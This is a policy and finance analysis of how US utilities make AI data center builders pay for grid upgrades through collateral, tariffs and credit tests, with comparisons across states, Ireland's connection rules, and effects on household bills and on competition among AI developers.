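The hyperscalers also differ on this test. S&P cut Oracle to the lowest investment-grade rating on July 9, 2026, because its data center construction was using up cash faster than revenue could replace it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*). Oracle's debt is about 4.3 times its yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, while Ranganathan of Reuters puts the ratio below 1 for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. S&P estimates that OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion in contracted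 future revenue, so a builder that leases a site to Oracle may depend indirectly on OpenAI.

OpenAI and Anthropic both want better credit ratings than builders like CoreWeave have. Bankers were pressing for both to get investment-grade ratings quickly, according to Rao's *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (2026). KBRA had given Anthropic the highest junk rating in June, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026). In late October, the three largest agencies had still not rated Anthropic.

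A test based on ratings can require security even from a company with ample cash. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, EconoTimes reports, and raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares in November. The June figure alone is about 60 times the $1.9 billion that a company with the required ratings would need for an exemption at a 500-megawatt site in Ohio. Without those ratings, Anthropic would have to post the full $188 million if it signed for that site itself.

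But the caution about Anthropic's credit has some basis. International Business Times' *Anthropic Raised Billions In A Record IPO* (2026) puts the company's commitments for computing and infrastructure at $900.9 billion through 2045, including $70.7 billion due within a year. Posting $188 million in security would be a nuisance for a company with this much cash, while the same requirement could stop a builder like DC BLOX.

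xAI has benefited from a stronger parent. SpaceX used much of a loan to pay off high-interest junk debt from Elon Musk's AI and social media companies, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Lines Up Blue Chip Credit Ratings* (2026). SpaceX's own rating depends partly on its AI customers, though. Euronews (2026) reports that Moody's cited computing deals with Anthropic and Google worth $75 billion as a reason to expect the AI business to improve.

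### Borrowing against a customer's contract

A builder with poor credit can still borrow cheaply if its customer has good credit. In March 2026 CoreWeave closed an $8.5 billion loan to provide computing that one customer had already contracted for. CoreWeave announced that Moody's rated the loan A3. AEP Ohio requires a company as a whole to have that rating. The loan is non-recourse, which means the lenders rely on the financed project for repayment and generally have no claim on the rest of CoreWeave.

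Two months later CoreWeave borrowed $3.1 billion against contracts with two other customers. Moody's rated that loan Ba2, two steps below investment grade, according to CoreWeave (2026). The customers' weaker credit probably explains much of the difference, though the loans' terms may also have mattered.

CoreWeave saves a lot by borrowing this way. The fixed-rate part of the March loan cost about 5.9 percent. In November its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said CoreWeave did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 at current yields. It planned another loan backed by customer contracts, at an expected 7 to 7.5 percent, about half what its junk bonds paid. It also expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits from customers within three months, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026).

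Utility security is harder to finance this way because it usually comes due before the builder has a customer's contract to borrow against. It also gives the lender nothing to repossess, whereas a loan for chips gives the lender a claim on the chips.

Much of the credit available to independent builders depends on the largest companies' leases. The top five American hyperscalers had $969 billion in lease commitments at the start of 2026, according to Moody's Ratings (2026). But even their finances are under strain. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts that the six largest hyperscalers, among which it counts SpaceX, will spend more cash than they generate in both 2026 and 2027. It also finds that these companies increasingly use guarantees and leases to pay for data centers.

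### Guarantees from Google, Nvidia and Broadcom

If a builder's tenant isn't creditworthy enough, a third company can guarantee the rent. Google has done this for Fluidstack, which rents out AI computing from data centers owned by others, including the bitcoin miners TeraWulf and Cipher Mining.

Google guaranteed $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's rent to TeraWulf in August 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and later raised the guarantee to $3.2 billion. In return, it received warrants giving it the right to buy about 14 percent of TeraWulf at a set price. Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack* puts the total rent at $6.7 billion over ten years, so Google guarantees almost half of it.

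The Cipher deal has a similar structure. Google guaranteed $1.4 billion of the roughly $3 billion that Fluidstack will pay over ten years for 168 megawatts of computing in Texas. Davis Polk's *Cipher Mining 168 MW, 10-year AI hosting agreement with Fluidstack* reports that Google got warrants for about 24 million shares, or 5.4 percent of Cipher. Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership with Fluidstack* reports that Google also backs $1.3 billion of Fluidstack's $9.5 billion, 25-year commitment at another TeraWulf site, in Texas. The three guarantees total $5.9 billion.

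These guarantees solve the lender's part of the timing problem. If Fluidstack stops paying rent, the lenders to TeraWulf and Cipher can turn to Google, which is rated AA+, for payment up to the guaranteed amount. Google pays nothing unless Fluidstack defaults, and it profits if the builders' shares rise. The guarantees cover rent rather than a utility's charges, but a builder with reliable rent should find it much easier to borrow for the security a utility requires.

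Nvidia has supported CoreWeave differently, by agreeing in September 2025 to buy, through April 2032, cloud computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to other customers. The order was initially worth $6.3 billion. If CoreWeave lost a customer, Nvidia would pay for the idle chips and get to use them. AllMind reports that Nvidia also bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares.

Broadcom, which supplies chips to Anthropic, guaranteed most of a $35 billion financing to buy them. The senior debt cost 5.75 percent. Investors demanded about 8.5 percent on the $4.4 billion of junior debt that relied on Anthropic's own credit, according to 许's *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, a Chinese report on the company's rating. If the guaranteed part had also cost 8.5 percent, the interest would have been about $840 million a year higher. That overstates the value of the guarantee, because investors would have charged more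 for junior debt anyway. Broadcom benefits by selling its chips, and in October it announced a second deal of this kind, for $63 billion.

A guarantee is most valuable when the guarantor's finances don't depend on the company it supports. Burns describes how quickly trouble spread among neoclouds in October 2026. The Australian neocloud Firmus dropped its plans to go public, and later that month investors sold CoreWeave's bonds after the South Korean neocloud Elice lost 32 percent of its value on its first day of trading. A utility that accepted one neocloud's guarantee for another could find both short of money at the same time, whereas Google has a large advertising business to fall back on.

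### Security that grows with the project

Utilities could also ease the timing problem by asking for less security at the start. The consulting firm E3 proposed this in *Balancing Risk and Growth* (July 2025). The Data Center Coalition, which had fought the tariff Ohio approved that month, paid for the paper and reviewed it before publication.

E3 recommends matching the security to what the utility could lose at each stage. A builder would pay a small fee and a deposit for the first studies. It would then post some collateral before the utility begins major spending and more before construction. Once the data center is running and paying its bills, the utility would reduce the security. E3 argues that this would help builders that need a signed power contract before they can attract tenants.

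For the $200 million substation and line in the Virginia example, the utility might spend $10 million on design, then order $60 million of equipment, then spend $130 million on construction. Under full upfront security, the builder posts $200 million when it signs. If the security follows the utility's commitments instead, the builder posts $10 million at first, raises it to $70 million when the utility orders the equipment, and raises it to $200 million before construction. The builder can then look for a tenant during the design stage with only $10 million at risk, and the security still covers other customers for what the utility has spent.

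This method works only if the utility waits for each payment before committing more money. A utility that orders scarce equipment early to save time needs security for those orders too. The method also doesn't cover costs that arise because the utility expected the data center, such as the cost of capacity that PJM bought for the data center or of a power plant in Georgia.

E3 also recommends accepting more kinds of security, including surety bonds, tenant guarantees and promises by investors to put in more money. It warns against charging twice for the same risk, and its case is strong because the utility has no unpaid cost on a substation that the builder has already paid for. In Virginia, a builder that pays for its equipment may still have to post the usual collateral, although part of that collateral covers shared lines and power plants.

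Consumer advocates have pushed for stricter terms because households may have to pay whatever a failed builder's security doesn't cover. Ohio's consumer advocate backed AEP Ohio's collateral rule, and the Synapse study of Mississippi warned against relying on a parent's guarantee. An investor's promise to provide more money has the same weakness, since the investor may be in financial trouble at the same time as the project.

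The advocates' concern is strongest just after a data center opens, when E3 would start reducing the security. If the utility rather than the builder paid for the $200 million of equipment, $175 million would still be outstanding after five years of depreciation. E3 answers that a builder that has spent billions of dollars on a working data center is unlikely to abandon it. That makes a default less likely, but it doesn't reduce what households would owe after one. A utility could instead reduce the security only as fast as it recovered the cost of the equipment, which would protect households better but tie up the builder's money for much longer.

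E3's proposal wouldn't remove the advantage of a strong balance sheet either. On its sample 100-point scorecard, a customer scoring below 50 must post full collateral upfront, and one scoring 75 or more posts little or none. A hypothetical new builder has permits for a 250-megawatt site, agrees to pay most of the utility's construction cost, signs a 12-year contract with minimum payments, and needs equipment that other customers could partly reuse. It scores 43, so it must post full collateral upfront. A hyperscaler with the same site gets 30 more points for its finances and its record at other sites, so it scores 73 and can post its collateral in stages.

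If both then sign construction contracts and expect to open within 18 months, the new builder's score rises to 51 and the hyperscaler's to 81. The new builder can then post collateral in stages, while the hyperscaler may be exempt. E3 gives a project as many points for having an investor with at least $1 billion as for having an investment-grade parent. With such an investor, the new builder would score 58 at the permit stage, enough to avoid posting all its collateral up front, even though it would fail AEP Ohio's credit test.

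## How the cases compare, and what has happened to household bills

Collateral covers only the costs that a contract assigns to the data center, and the cases assign quite different ones.

| Case | What the data center pays for | Who owes it | When | Who bears the loss if the data center leaves | What other customers still share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio | At least 85% of the wires capacity it reserves | Each new data center above 25 MW | Monthly for up to 12 years, with collateral at the start | Other customers, beyond the exit fee and collateral | New regional lines |
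| Dominion, Virginia | Its own substation and line, plus minimum charges for wires and plants | Each large new customer | Up front for its own equipment, then monthly for 14 years | Other customers, beyond the minimum charges and collateral | Regional lines and power plants |
| PJM capacity market | One year of capacity at the auction price | All electricity users | During the year covered | All electricity users | The higher price of existing plants |
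| Entergy and Meta, Louisiana | Its own lines and substations, plus 15 years of payments for three gas plants | Meta | Up front for its own equipment, monthly for the plants | Mostly Meta during the contract, other customers afterward | A 60-mile line and the plants' later costs |
| Georgia Power | Whatever its contract sets | Customers above 100 MW that sign | Mostly monthly | Other customers, who also carry plants built for companies that never sign | Plant costs that the contracts don't cover |
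| xAI, Memphis | Its own turbines and a new substation | xAI | As it builds | xAI's investors | Possibly higher gas prices |
| White House pledge | All the new plants and grid upgrades it needs | Companies that signed | Not specified | Depends on the contract or tariff | Nothing, if the companies keep it literally |

The cases differ most in whether a data center pays for the equipment it needs or pays a rate based on average costs. Meta's payments depend on the cost of three specific gas plants, and Dominion's large customers will pay for their own substations. But a data center in Ohio pays the same price per kilowatt no matter how much its lines cost.

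Regional upgrades are still the hardest to charge to one data center. *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026) discusses this problem in connection with Google's deal with the utility AES Indiana. Ohio, Virginia and Louisiana all share the cost of at least some of the larger lines among all customers.

The length of the commitment matters nearly as much. If a utility depreciates a line over 40 years, 70 percent of the cost is still unrecovered when an Ohio contract ends, and 65 percent when a Virginia contract ends. About half the cost of Meta's gas plants will be unrecovered when its contract ends. These balances become losses only if nobody else needs the equipment, which is more likely for a substation on a data center's property than for a regional line.

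Georgia and PJM can also commit other customers to payments before a data center has signed a contract. The commitment lasts for decades in Georgia and for a year at a time in PJM's ordinary auctions.

### Tariffs in the rest of the country

AEP Ohio's terms were unusual when it proposed them in 2024, but many utilities have since adopted something similar. Latitude Media (2025) reported that 65 or more large-load tariffs were pending or in force in 34 states at the end of 2025, and that at least 46 of them were new that year. The count comes from the Smart Electric Power Alliance, an industry nonprofit that keeps a public database with the N.C. Clean Energy Technology Center. By the end of March 2026 the database held 77 filings. (E3's smaller count of 25 utilities in 19 states, mentioned earlier, covers only approved tariffs specific to data centers.)

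The national figures below come mostly from CoBank's *The state of large load rate design*, which summarizes the database. The contract length comes from the American Public Power Association's description of a separate review of 55 tariffs by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle. Indiana Michigan Power's terms come partly from Lindemann (2026), *Database of Emerging Large-Load Tariffs (DELTa)*.

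| Term | Across the country | AEP Ohio | Dominion | Indiana Michigan Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | About 50 MW on average | 25 MW | 25 MW | 150 MW |
| Minimum contract | 12 years (median of tariffs proposed since 2025) | 8 years plus a ramp of up to 4 | 14 years | 12 years |
| Minimum payment | About 80%, where the tariff sets a number | 85% for wires | 85% for wires, 60% for generation | 80% |
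| Leaving early | Exit fee, often after a free reduction of about 20% | 36 months of minimum charges, after five years beyond the ramp | Minimum charges for the rest of the contract | Exit fee, after year 5 |

By these measures, Ohio is now fairly ordinary. But the averages make the typical tariff look stricter than it is, because only 33 of the 77 filings set a numerical minimum payment and only 44 require additional collateral. Some of the other filings serve a different purpose, such as a Nevada tariff that lets large customers choose to buy clean energy.

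In the Berkeley Lab and Brattle review, the median minimum contract length was five years among older tariffs and is now more than twice that. Martucci (2026), in *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules*, reported in September that the average size threshold had also risen since early 2025. Minimum payments and collateral are now standard, and exit fees and fixed ramp schedules are becoming more common. Some newer tariffs also include a hold-harmless test, meant to show that existing customers are not subsidizing the new one.

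When many paper mills, car plants and textile factories closed between the 1970s and the 1990s, utilities' remaining customers often paid for the equipment built to serve those plants. A data center may be easier to abandon than a factory because its owner can move the servers and storage elsewhere. CoBank cites a McKinsey forecast that servers and storage will account for about 65 percent of worldwide data center investment through 2030.

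Most of these tariffs, like Ohio's, do little about a data center that stays but needs unusually expensive equipment. Evergy, a Kansas utility, tries to address this by charging data centers about 10 percent more than its standard industrial price, to reflect the cost of new power plants.

A surcharge of that size may not cover all the costs a data center adds. In the first section's example, a data center that needed a new power plant added $320 million a year in costs and paid $220 million, so each of the million households paid $100 more. A 10 percent surcharge would raise $22 million and cut each household's increase to $78. Florida Power & Light more directly charges large customers a separate fee meant to recover the cost of the additional generation they need.

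### A guideline in Pennsylvania and a law in Florida

Pennsylvania's utility commission published a model tariff on April 30, 2026, after more than a year of hearings and comments. Energy Central reports that the tariff is not binding. The model encourages utilities to charge a data center for any upgrade they would not need "but for" that data center, even if other customers later benefit. That goes further than Virginia's order, which covers only connecting equipment.

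The parties disagreed about which customers the tariff should cover. According to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *Interconnection and Tariffs for Large Load Customers* (2026), the state's consumer advocate wanted a threshold of 25 megawatts for the larger utilities, while the utilities PPL and FirstEnergy wanted 200. PPL argued that a departing customer leaves a smaller loss in Pennsylvania than in states such as Indiana, because Pennsylvania's utilities don't build power plants for their customers. It also said a low threshold could force ordinary factories to post more security than their risk justifies.

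The commission set the threshold at 50 megawatts for a single customer and 100 for a group, and let utilities apply the terms to smaller customers. PPL's point about power plants is a good reason to require less collateral, but not to set a higher threshold, because a 100-megawatt data center can still leave behind a substation that its payments haven't covered.

A guideline can also be weaker than what utilities already require. Pennsylvania's commission suggested contracts of at least five years in its November 2025 draft, while PPL's large-customer tariff requires ten.

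A Florida law that took effect on July 1, 2026, declares that very large users impose "a disproportionate risk" on other customers. It requires the state commission to reduce that risk "as much as possible" and to prevent costs from shifting to the general public.

Duke Energy Florida withdrew an earlier proposal and filed a new one to comply. The commission's staff describe it in *Petition for a limited proceeding to approve large load tariff* (Guffey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). New customers of 50 megawatts or more would prepay the full estimated cost of extending service and pay a nonrefundable "system impact fee." They would also post security and sign a contract with minimum monthly bills.

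The state's consumer advocate and the advocacy group Florida Rising asked the commission to dismiss the proposal, arguing that it did not meet the law's requirements. The commission refused and held a hearing. In October its staff recommended changes to several terms, including the security requirement, before a vote scheduled for November 3.

One weakness is that Duke's new customers would pay its existing business rates until a future rate case creates a class for them. Duke's current rate settlement runs through 2027. Until then, a data center could pay for its own connection but only an average price for the power plants it needs.

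Customers and consumer advocates in Florida can argue that a tariff violates the statute, whereas a Pennsylvania utility can depart from that state's guideline if its regulators agree. But the Florida statute's phrase "as much as possible" is vague, so the state's commission still has to decide how much protection is enough.

### What studies of rates have found

Several studies compare states and generally find that prices did not rise quickly where demand did. *Leveraging Large Loads to Improve the US Electricity System* (2026), by the consulting firm Bates White, plotted each state's change in electricity demand between 2019 and 2024 against its change in retail price and found no correlation. States such as Texas and Virginia had the largest growth in demand, largely because of data centers, and the smallest rate increases. California and New York had the largest price increases even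 though their demand fell.

*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Berkeley Lab researchers found much the same pattern, except in the PJM region.

Growth in demand may have kept prices down by spreading the cost of existing equipment over more electricity sales. But companies also choose states where power is cheap and plentiful, so low prices may attract data centers rather than result from them. Other costs can also hide data centers' effect on prices. Between 2019 and 2023, regulators let California's three largest utilities collect $27 billion for wildfire prevention and insurance, costs unrelated to data centers.

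Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group (2025) list many other influences on state prices, including fuel, the age of existing equipment and whether supply is tight. They do not try to predict whether past trends will continue.

According to Beer and colleagues, a Georgia Tech working paper found a small average increase in rates in a subset of American counties after the first data center arrived. Following a county over time is closer to a test of cause than comparing Texas with California, but the finding doesn't show whether today's much larger clusters of data centers have the same effect.

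### E3's studies and who paid for them

Beer and colleagues at E3 examined 11 quantitative studies and found "no evidence" that other customers had historically subsidized data centers. The Data Center Coalition paid for their paper and reviewed it before publication.

E3 did some of those studies itself. In one, for the Virginia legislature's audit commission, it found no past or present cost shift from data centers to households or small businesses. In another, of Amazon data centers in four utility territories, it found that the average site paid $3.4 million more than it cost to serve.

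CloudHQ paid for the June 2026 study of a hypothetical Virginia data center, which the first section describes. E3 paid for a third study itself, but that study calculates what data centers would pay under different tariffs, not the effect on households.

The claim of "no evidence" is too strong. Dominion's cost study, described earlier, found that its largest customers provided a much lower return on transmission than another class of large business customers. That result covers only transmission, so it doesn't contradict E3's broader finding for Virginia, but it is still quantitative evidence of a possible subsidy.

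Some cost studies also can't detect the most important kind of cost shift. In the Virginia example, a new regional line raised household bills even though the data center paid its full share of the transmission pool. A study that used the pool's average cost would find no cost shift.

Beer and colleagues accept some of these limits. They write that few quantitative studies exist, that many rely on correlation, and that the risk of a cost shift "is not absent."

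### Studies that find added costs

The clearest evidence that data centers have raised costs comes from PJM's capacity market, where the independent monitor attributes billions of dollars a year in costs to them. Beer and colleagues at E3 partly agree. They attribute about half of the first large price increase, between the 2024/25 and 2025/26 auctions, to growth in demand, mainly from data centers, and the rest to causes such as plant retirements and changes in market rules.

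No comparable estimate exists for other cost shifts. Martin and Peskoe don't give a national total, and Glaser Schoff and colleagues couldn't calculate the net effect on Mississippi households because the key filings are confidential.

The utility industry claims that data centers save customers money, but its figures are also hard to check. EEI, the trade group for investor-owned utilities, cites Entergy's estimate that its 2.3 million customers in Arkansas, Louisiana and Mississippi will save $7 billion because of data centers (EEI, 2026). That comes to about $3,000 per customer, or $17 a month if spread over 15 years. As with Entergy's earlier claims for Mississippi, the estimate depends on which plants the company would have built without the data centers.

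### Why the findings can all be right

Bates White's comparison ends in 2024, before the first of PJM's high capacity prices took effect in June 2025. The comparison therefore does not cover the largest known cost that data centers have added.

Suppose a household's yearly bill fell from $1,000 to $900 by 2024 because data centers helped pay for the existing grid. Then, in 2025, data center growth doubled the price of capacity, which added $82 a year to the bill. A study that ended in 2024 would show a $100 saving, and a study of the capacity auction would show an $82 increase. Both would be correct, and the household would still pay $18 less than at the start. That saving could disappear if demand kept growing and the utility had to build expensive plants.

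State averages also hide differences between utilities. If a tenth of a state's households pay $100 more because their utility built a plant for a data center, and the rest pay $20 less, the state's average bill falls by $8. A study of the first utility would still correctly find that costs had shifted to its households.

The evidence through 2024 therefore gives little reason to blame data centers for the general rise in American electricity prices. But it is weak evidence about the next decade, when customers will pay for plants and lines that utilities are only now starting to build.

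### Who keeps the savings from higher sales

Even when a data center pays more than it costs to serve, households benefit only if regulators lower household rates. Rates should fall when electricity sales grow faster than costs. In *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, Burgess (2026), a consultant at Current Energy Group, argues that some utilities are trying to "lock in" higher rates by combining updated costs with older, lower sales figures.

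In the first section's example, a data center that needs little new equipment raises the utility's yearly costs to $1.08 billion and its sales from 10 billion to 12 billion kilowatt-hours. The correct price is 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, but if the commission divides the new costs by the old sales, the price is 10.8 cents.

| Sales figure used to set rates | Price per kilowatt-hour | Household's yearly bill | Revenue above cost |
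|---|---|---|---|
| New sales, 12 billion kWh | 9 cents | $900 | None |
| Old sales, 10 billion kWh | 10.8 cents | $1,080 | $216 million |

The household pays $80 more than before the data center came, although the data center should have saved it $100. The utility keeps the extra $216 million a year until the next rate case, unless the commission orders a refund.

Utilities have reason to be cautious about sales forecasts. If the commission sets the price at 9 cents and the data center opens a year late, the utility collects $900 million from households and falls $180 million short of its costs. But a contract with minimum payments can cover much of that shortfall, which weakens the case for ignoring the new sales. A commission could also compare actual sales with the forecast each year and refund or collect the difference.

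The same problem applies to rate freezes, which EEI presents as a benefit of data centers. Regulators have approved freezes lasting several years in Alabama, Georgia and Iowa. A freeze protects households if the utility's costs rise, but it stops rates from falling if sales grow faster than costs. When the freeze ends, the cost of plants built during it may be added to rates.

### Ireland's approach

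Data centers use a much larger share of the electricity in Ireland than in the United States as a whole. They used 23 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, according to FactCheckNI's *Energy on this island* (2026), and their consumption had grown about sixfold since 2015.

Two campaign groups, Friends of the Earth Ireland and Beyond Fossil Fuels, commissioned the ecological economist Seán Fearon to estimate how this growth affected household bills (CUSP, *The Cost of Data Centres*, 2026). Fearon used hourly data from 2015 to 2023 to model Ireland's wholesale market with and without the data centers' demand. In that market, as in PJM's, the most expensive plant needed to meet demand sets the price that all the plants receive. The data centers' steady demand meant that gas plants set the price more often.

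Fearon found that this cost the average household €360 over the nine years, or about €40 a year, and cost all households together €715 million. Friends of the Earth Ireland's *The cost of data centre growth in Ireland* (2026) forecasts another €1.43 billion between 2025 and 2034 if government policy doesn't change.

The estimate covers wholesale costs, so it leaves out any savings from data centers' payments toward the existing network. It also depends heavily on the price of gas, which rose sharply during the energy crisis that began in 2021. The economist Muireann Lynch agrees that data centers impose "massive costs" on the Irish system, but says that whether they pay enough to cover them is "not straightforward" (Lynch 2026, *Do data centres pay their own way?*).

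Ireland's regulator now requires new data centers to add electricity supply, under a December 2025 policy that ended an effective moratorium on new connections. The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) reports that each new data center must have power plants or batteries, on site or nearby, that match its demand. The rule applies to connections of 10 megavolt-amperes or more, roughly 10 megawatts. Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* reports that, within six years of connecting, the data center must also support new renewable generation equal to at least 80 percent of its yearly electricity use.

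This is close to what PJM's market monitor wants, and far stricter than anything PJM has adopted. It should protect households from shortages, but it may not remove the price effect that Fearon measured. If data centers meet the rule with gas plants, gas will still set the price in many hours. The renewable requirement should help, but a data center can meet it over a whole year and still depend on gas when there is little wind.

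Three environmental groups are challenging the policy because it lets data centers rely on fossil fuels. The High Court began hearing the case in November, according to The Irish Times' *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy* (2026).

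## What grid costs do to competition among AI developers

The terms on which utilities sell power may affect which AI developers can compete. Electricity is a small part of the cost of frontier compute, so higher rates alone are unlikely to drive any developer out. Access to finance and delays in getting power probably matter more, but the evidence on both is indirect.

### Power's share of the cost of computing

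Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, models the yearly cost of a typical data center with 1 gigawatt of AI equipment, owned by an American hyperscaler. The total is about $8.5 billion, which includes the cost of chips and buildings spread over their useful lives. The equipment runs at 71 percent of capacity on average, cooling and other overhead add 14 percent, and the site pays 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour:

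1 million kilowatts × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 = about $590 million a year

Electricity is 7 percent of the total cost of computing, so a 20 percent rise in its price would make computing cost about 1.4 percent more. The increase depends somewhat on how long the chips last. Epoch AI puts the total cost at $13 billion a year if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven, so the same price rise would add between 0.9 and 1.7 percent.

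*Competition issues surrounding the energy and environmental impact of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), by France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, cites estimates that electricity makes up 30 to 50 percent of a data center's operating costs. Electricity's share of total cost is lower, because operating costs exclude the purchase of chips and buildings, which account for most of what an AI data center costs.

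Grid equipment is also a small share of the cost of an AI campus. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion, including $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. If the power infrastructure doubled in price, the campus would cost about 5 percent more.

Interest rates have a larger effect than power prices. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a 1-gigawatt campus at about $41 billion. If the owner borrowed all of it, one extra percentage point of interest would cost $410 million in the first year, more than three times as much as the 20 percent rise in power prices. A builder with weak credit is therefore at a much greater disadvantage when it pays for chips and buildings than when it pays the utility.

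### The same data center under five tariffs

Power prices vary a lot from one utility to another. In E3's *Large Load Tariff Whitepaper*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated what the same 25-megawatt data center would pay under five sets of rates. The last two columns of the table below apply those prices to Epoch AI's 1-gigawatt site.

| Utility and rate | Price per kWh | Yearly bill, 25 MW | Yearly power cost, 1 GW | Share of total cost, 1 GW |
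|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion, Virginia (GS-4, the older rate) | 6.5 cents | $13 million | $464 million | 5.5% |
| Dominion, Virginia (GS-5, from 2027) | 8.0 cents | $16 million | $564 million | 6.7% |
| Oncor, Texas | About 8.2 cents | $16 million | $580 million | 6.8% |
| Commonwealth Edison, Illinois | 8.9 cents | $17 million | $628 million | 7.4% |
| Georgia Power | 9.4 cents | $18 million | $669 million | 7.8% |

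(For Oncor, the paper's summary table gives 5.44 cents, but its listed charges add up to about 8.2, and the chart in E3's *Comparing Large Load Tariffs for Data Centers Across U.S. Utilities* (2026) shows GS-4 as the cheapest. The Illinois figure is probably too high for a large site, because it includes charges for local distribution equipment.)

Georgia Power's price is 44 percent above Dominion's old one, but the difference comes to only 2.4 percent of the cost of a 1-gigawatt site. Dominion's move from GS-4 to GS-5 raises the price by about a fifth and the site's total cost by 1.2 percent.

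The new rate, GS-5, costs more per kilowatt-hour for customers that are slow to use the capacity they reserved. It has a minimum charge based on that capacity, so a customer using only half would pay roughly 9 to 10 cents a kilowatt-hour instead of 8. This is more likely to happen to a newcomer still looking for tenants than to a hyperscaler installing its own chips.

Feng and colleagues left out collateral, exit fees and the wait for a connection because these vary too much to compare. These terms are the most likely to separate strong companies from weak ones.

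### Who owns AI computing and who uses it

The five largest hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The companies that develop the leading models are a different group. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five of them used, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

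| AI developer | Computing used, December 2025 | Where it comes from | Who arranges the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100s | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies | Cloud companies and the builders of its sites |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Part of Google's own capacity | Mostly Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rented from Amazon and Google, and since 2026 from CoreWeave and SpaceX | Its landlords and their suppliers |
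| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Part of Meta's own capacity, plus some rented | Meta at its own sites, as in Louisiana |
| xAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX's data centers in Memphis | SpaceX, from turbines and the local utility |

The estimates are rough. Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, so it may have had more than OpenAI.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026) says their partnership deals buy reserved chip capacity, networking and storage rather than data center real estate. Smaller developers also mostly rent. CERRE's *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from a Brussels think tank, notes that many now build on models whose weights anyone can download. This lets them avoid the largest training costs. These companies pay for power through their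 rent or the price of a cloud service.

Ownership of data centers can therefore become more concentrated while competition among AI developers increases, and this seems to have happened. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026), the number of developers offering the best available combinations of model quality and price rose from two to eight in three years. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic because entry is expensive. Some of the eight developers are Chinese, so their success is little evidence about the effects of American grid rules.

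Computing may become concentrated among a few developers for reasons unrelated to the grid. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If two companies started with 20 percent and grew a third faster than the world total each year, they would have about 80 percent within five years. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. Rapidly growing revenue and the investment it attracts explain this growth much better than utility rates do.

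### Cash tied up before a site opens

For a 1-gigawatt site, Ohio's formula requires about $375 million in collateral from a customer that fails the credit test. Virginia requires between $450 million and $1.5 billion. These sums are 1 to 4 percent of what the campus costs, so a builder that has already raised the rest of the money can probably raise them too. But a builder often needs the collateral before it has a tenant to borrow against. DC BLOX's paused project is direct evidence that this can stop a builder, though it is only one case.

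Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) offers contrary evidence. It traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's computing, much of it before the company's revenue rose sharply. About $15.2 billion of that paid for five data center sites with 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. The builders include TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, none of which is a hyperscaler, and they borrowed the money before construction began. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.

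That conclusion is sound for Anthropic, but it doesn't settle whether the security that utilities require keeps smaller companies out. At the five sites, the builders already had access to power and Google backed the rent. The sites show that lenders will pay for a building under those conditions, but they are little evidence of whether lenders would fund a builder that still needs money to secure power.

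The Information called capital the main bottleneck in AI construction when it introduced a panel of neocloud executives. Capital may limit small neoclouds more than leading AI developers, because a leading developer with a supplier's backing can borrow on terms that a small neocloud cannot get.

### Contracts that outlast the forecasts

AI developers often have to buy computing before they know how much customers will want, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes. If they buy too little, customers run into usage limits and may leave for a competitor. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026), Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, describes the range of possible outcomes a year or two ahead as "really, really wide." A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue would have $32 billion after two years if it grew by 5 percent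 a month, and $51 billion if it grew by 7 percent.

A utility contract of 12 or 14 years extends far beyond any such forecast, and the chips will probably need replacing at least once before the contract ends. But the utility's minimum charge is a small part of the financial risk. An idle 1-gigawatt site in Ohio would owe about $69 million a year for wires, while Anthropic's commitments for computing and infrastructure total $900.9 billion through 2045.

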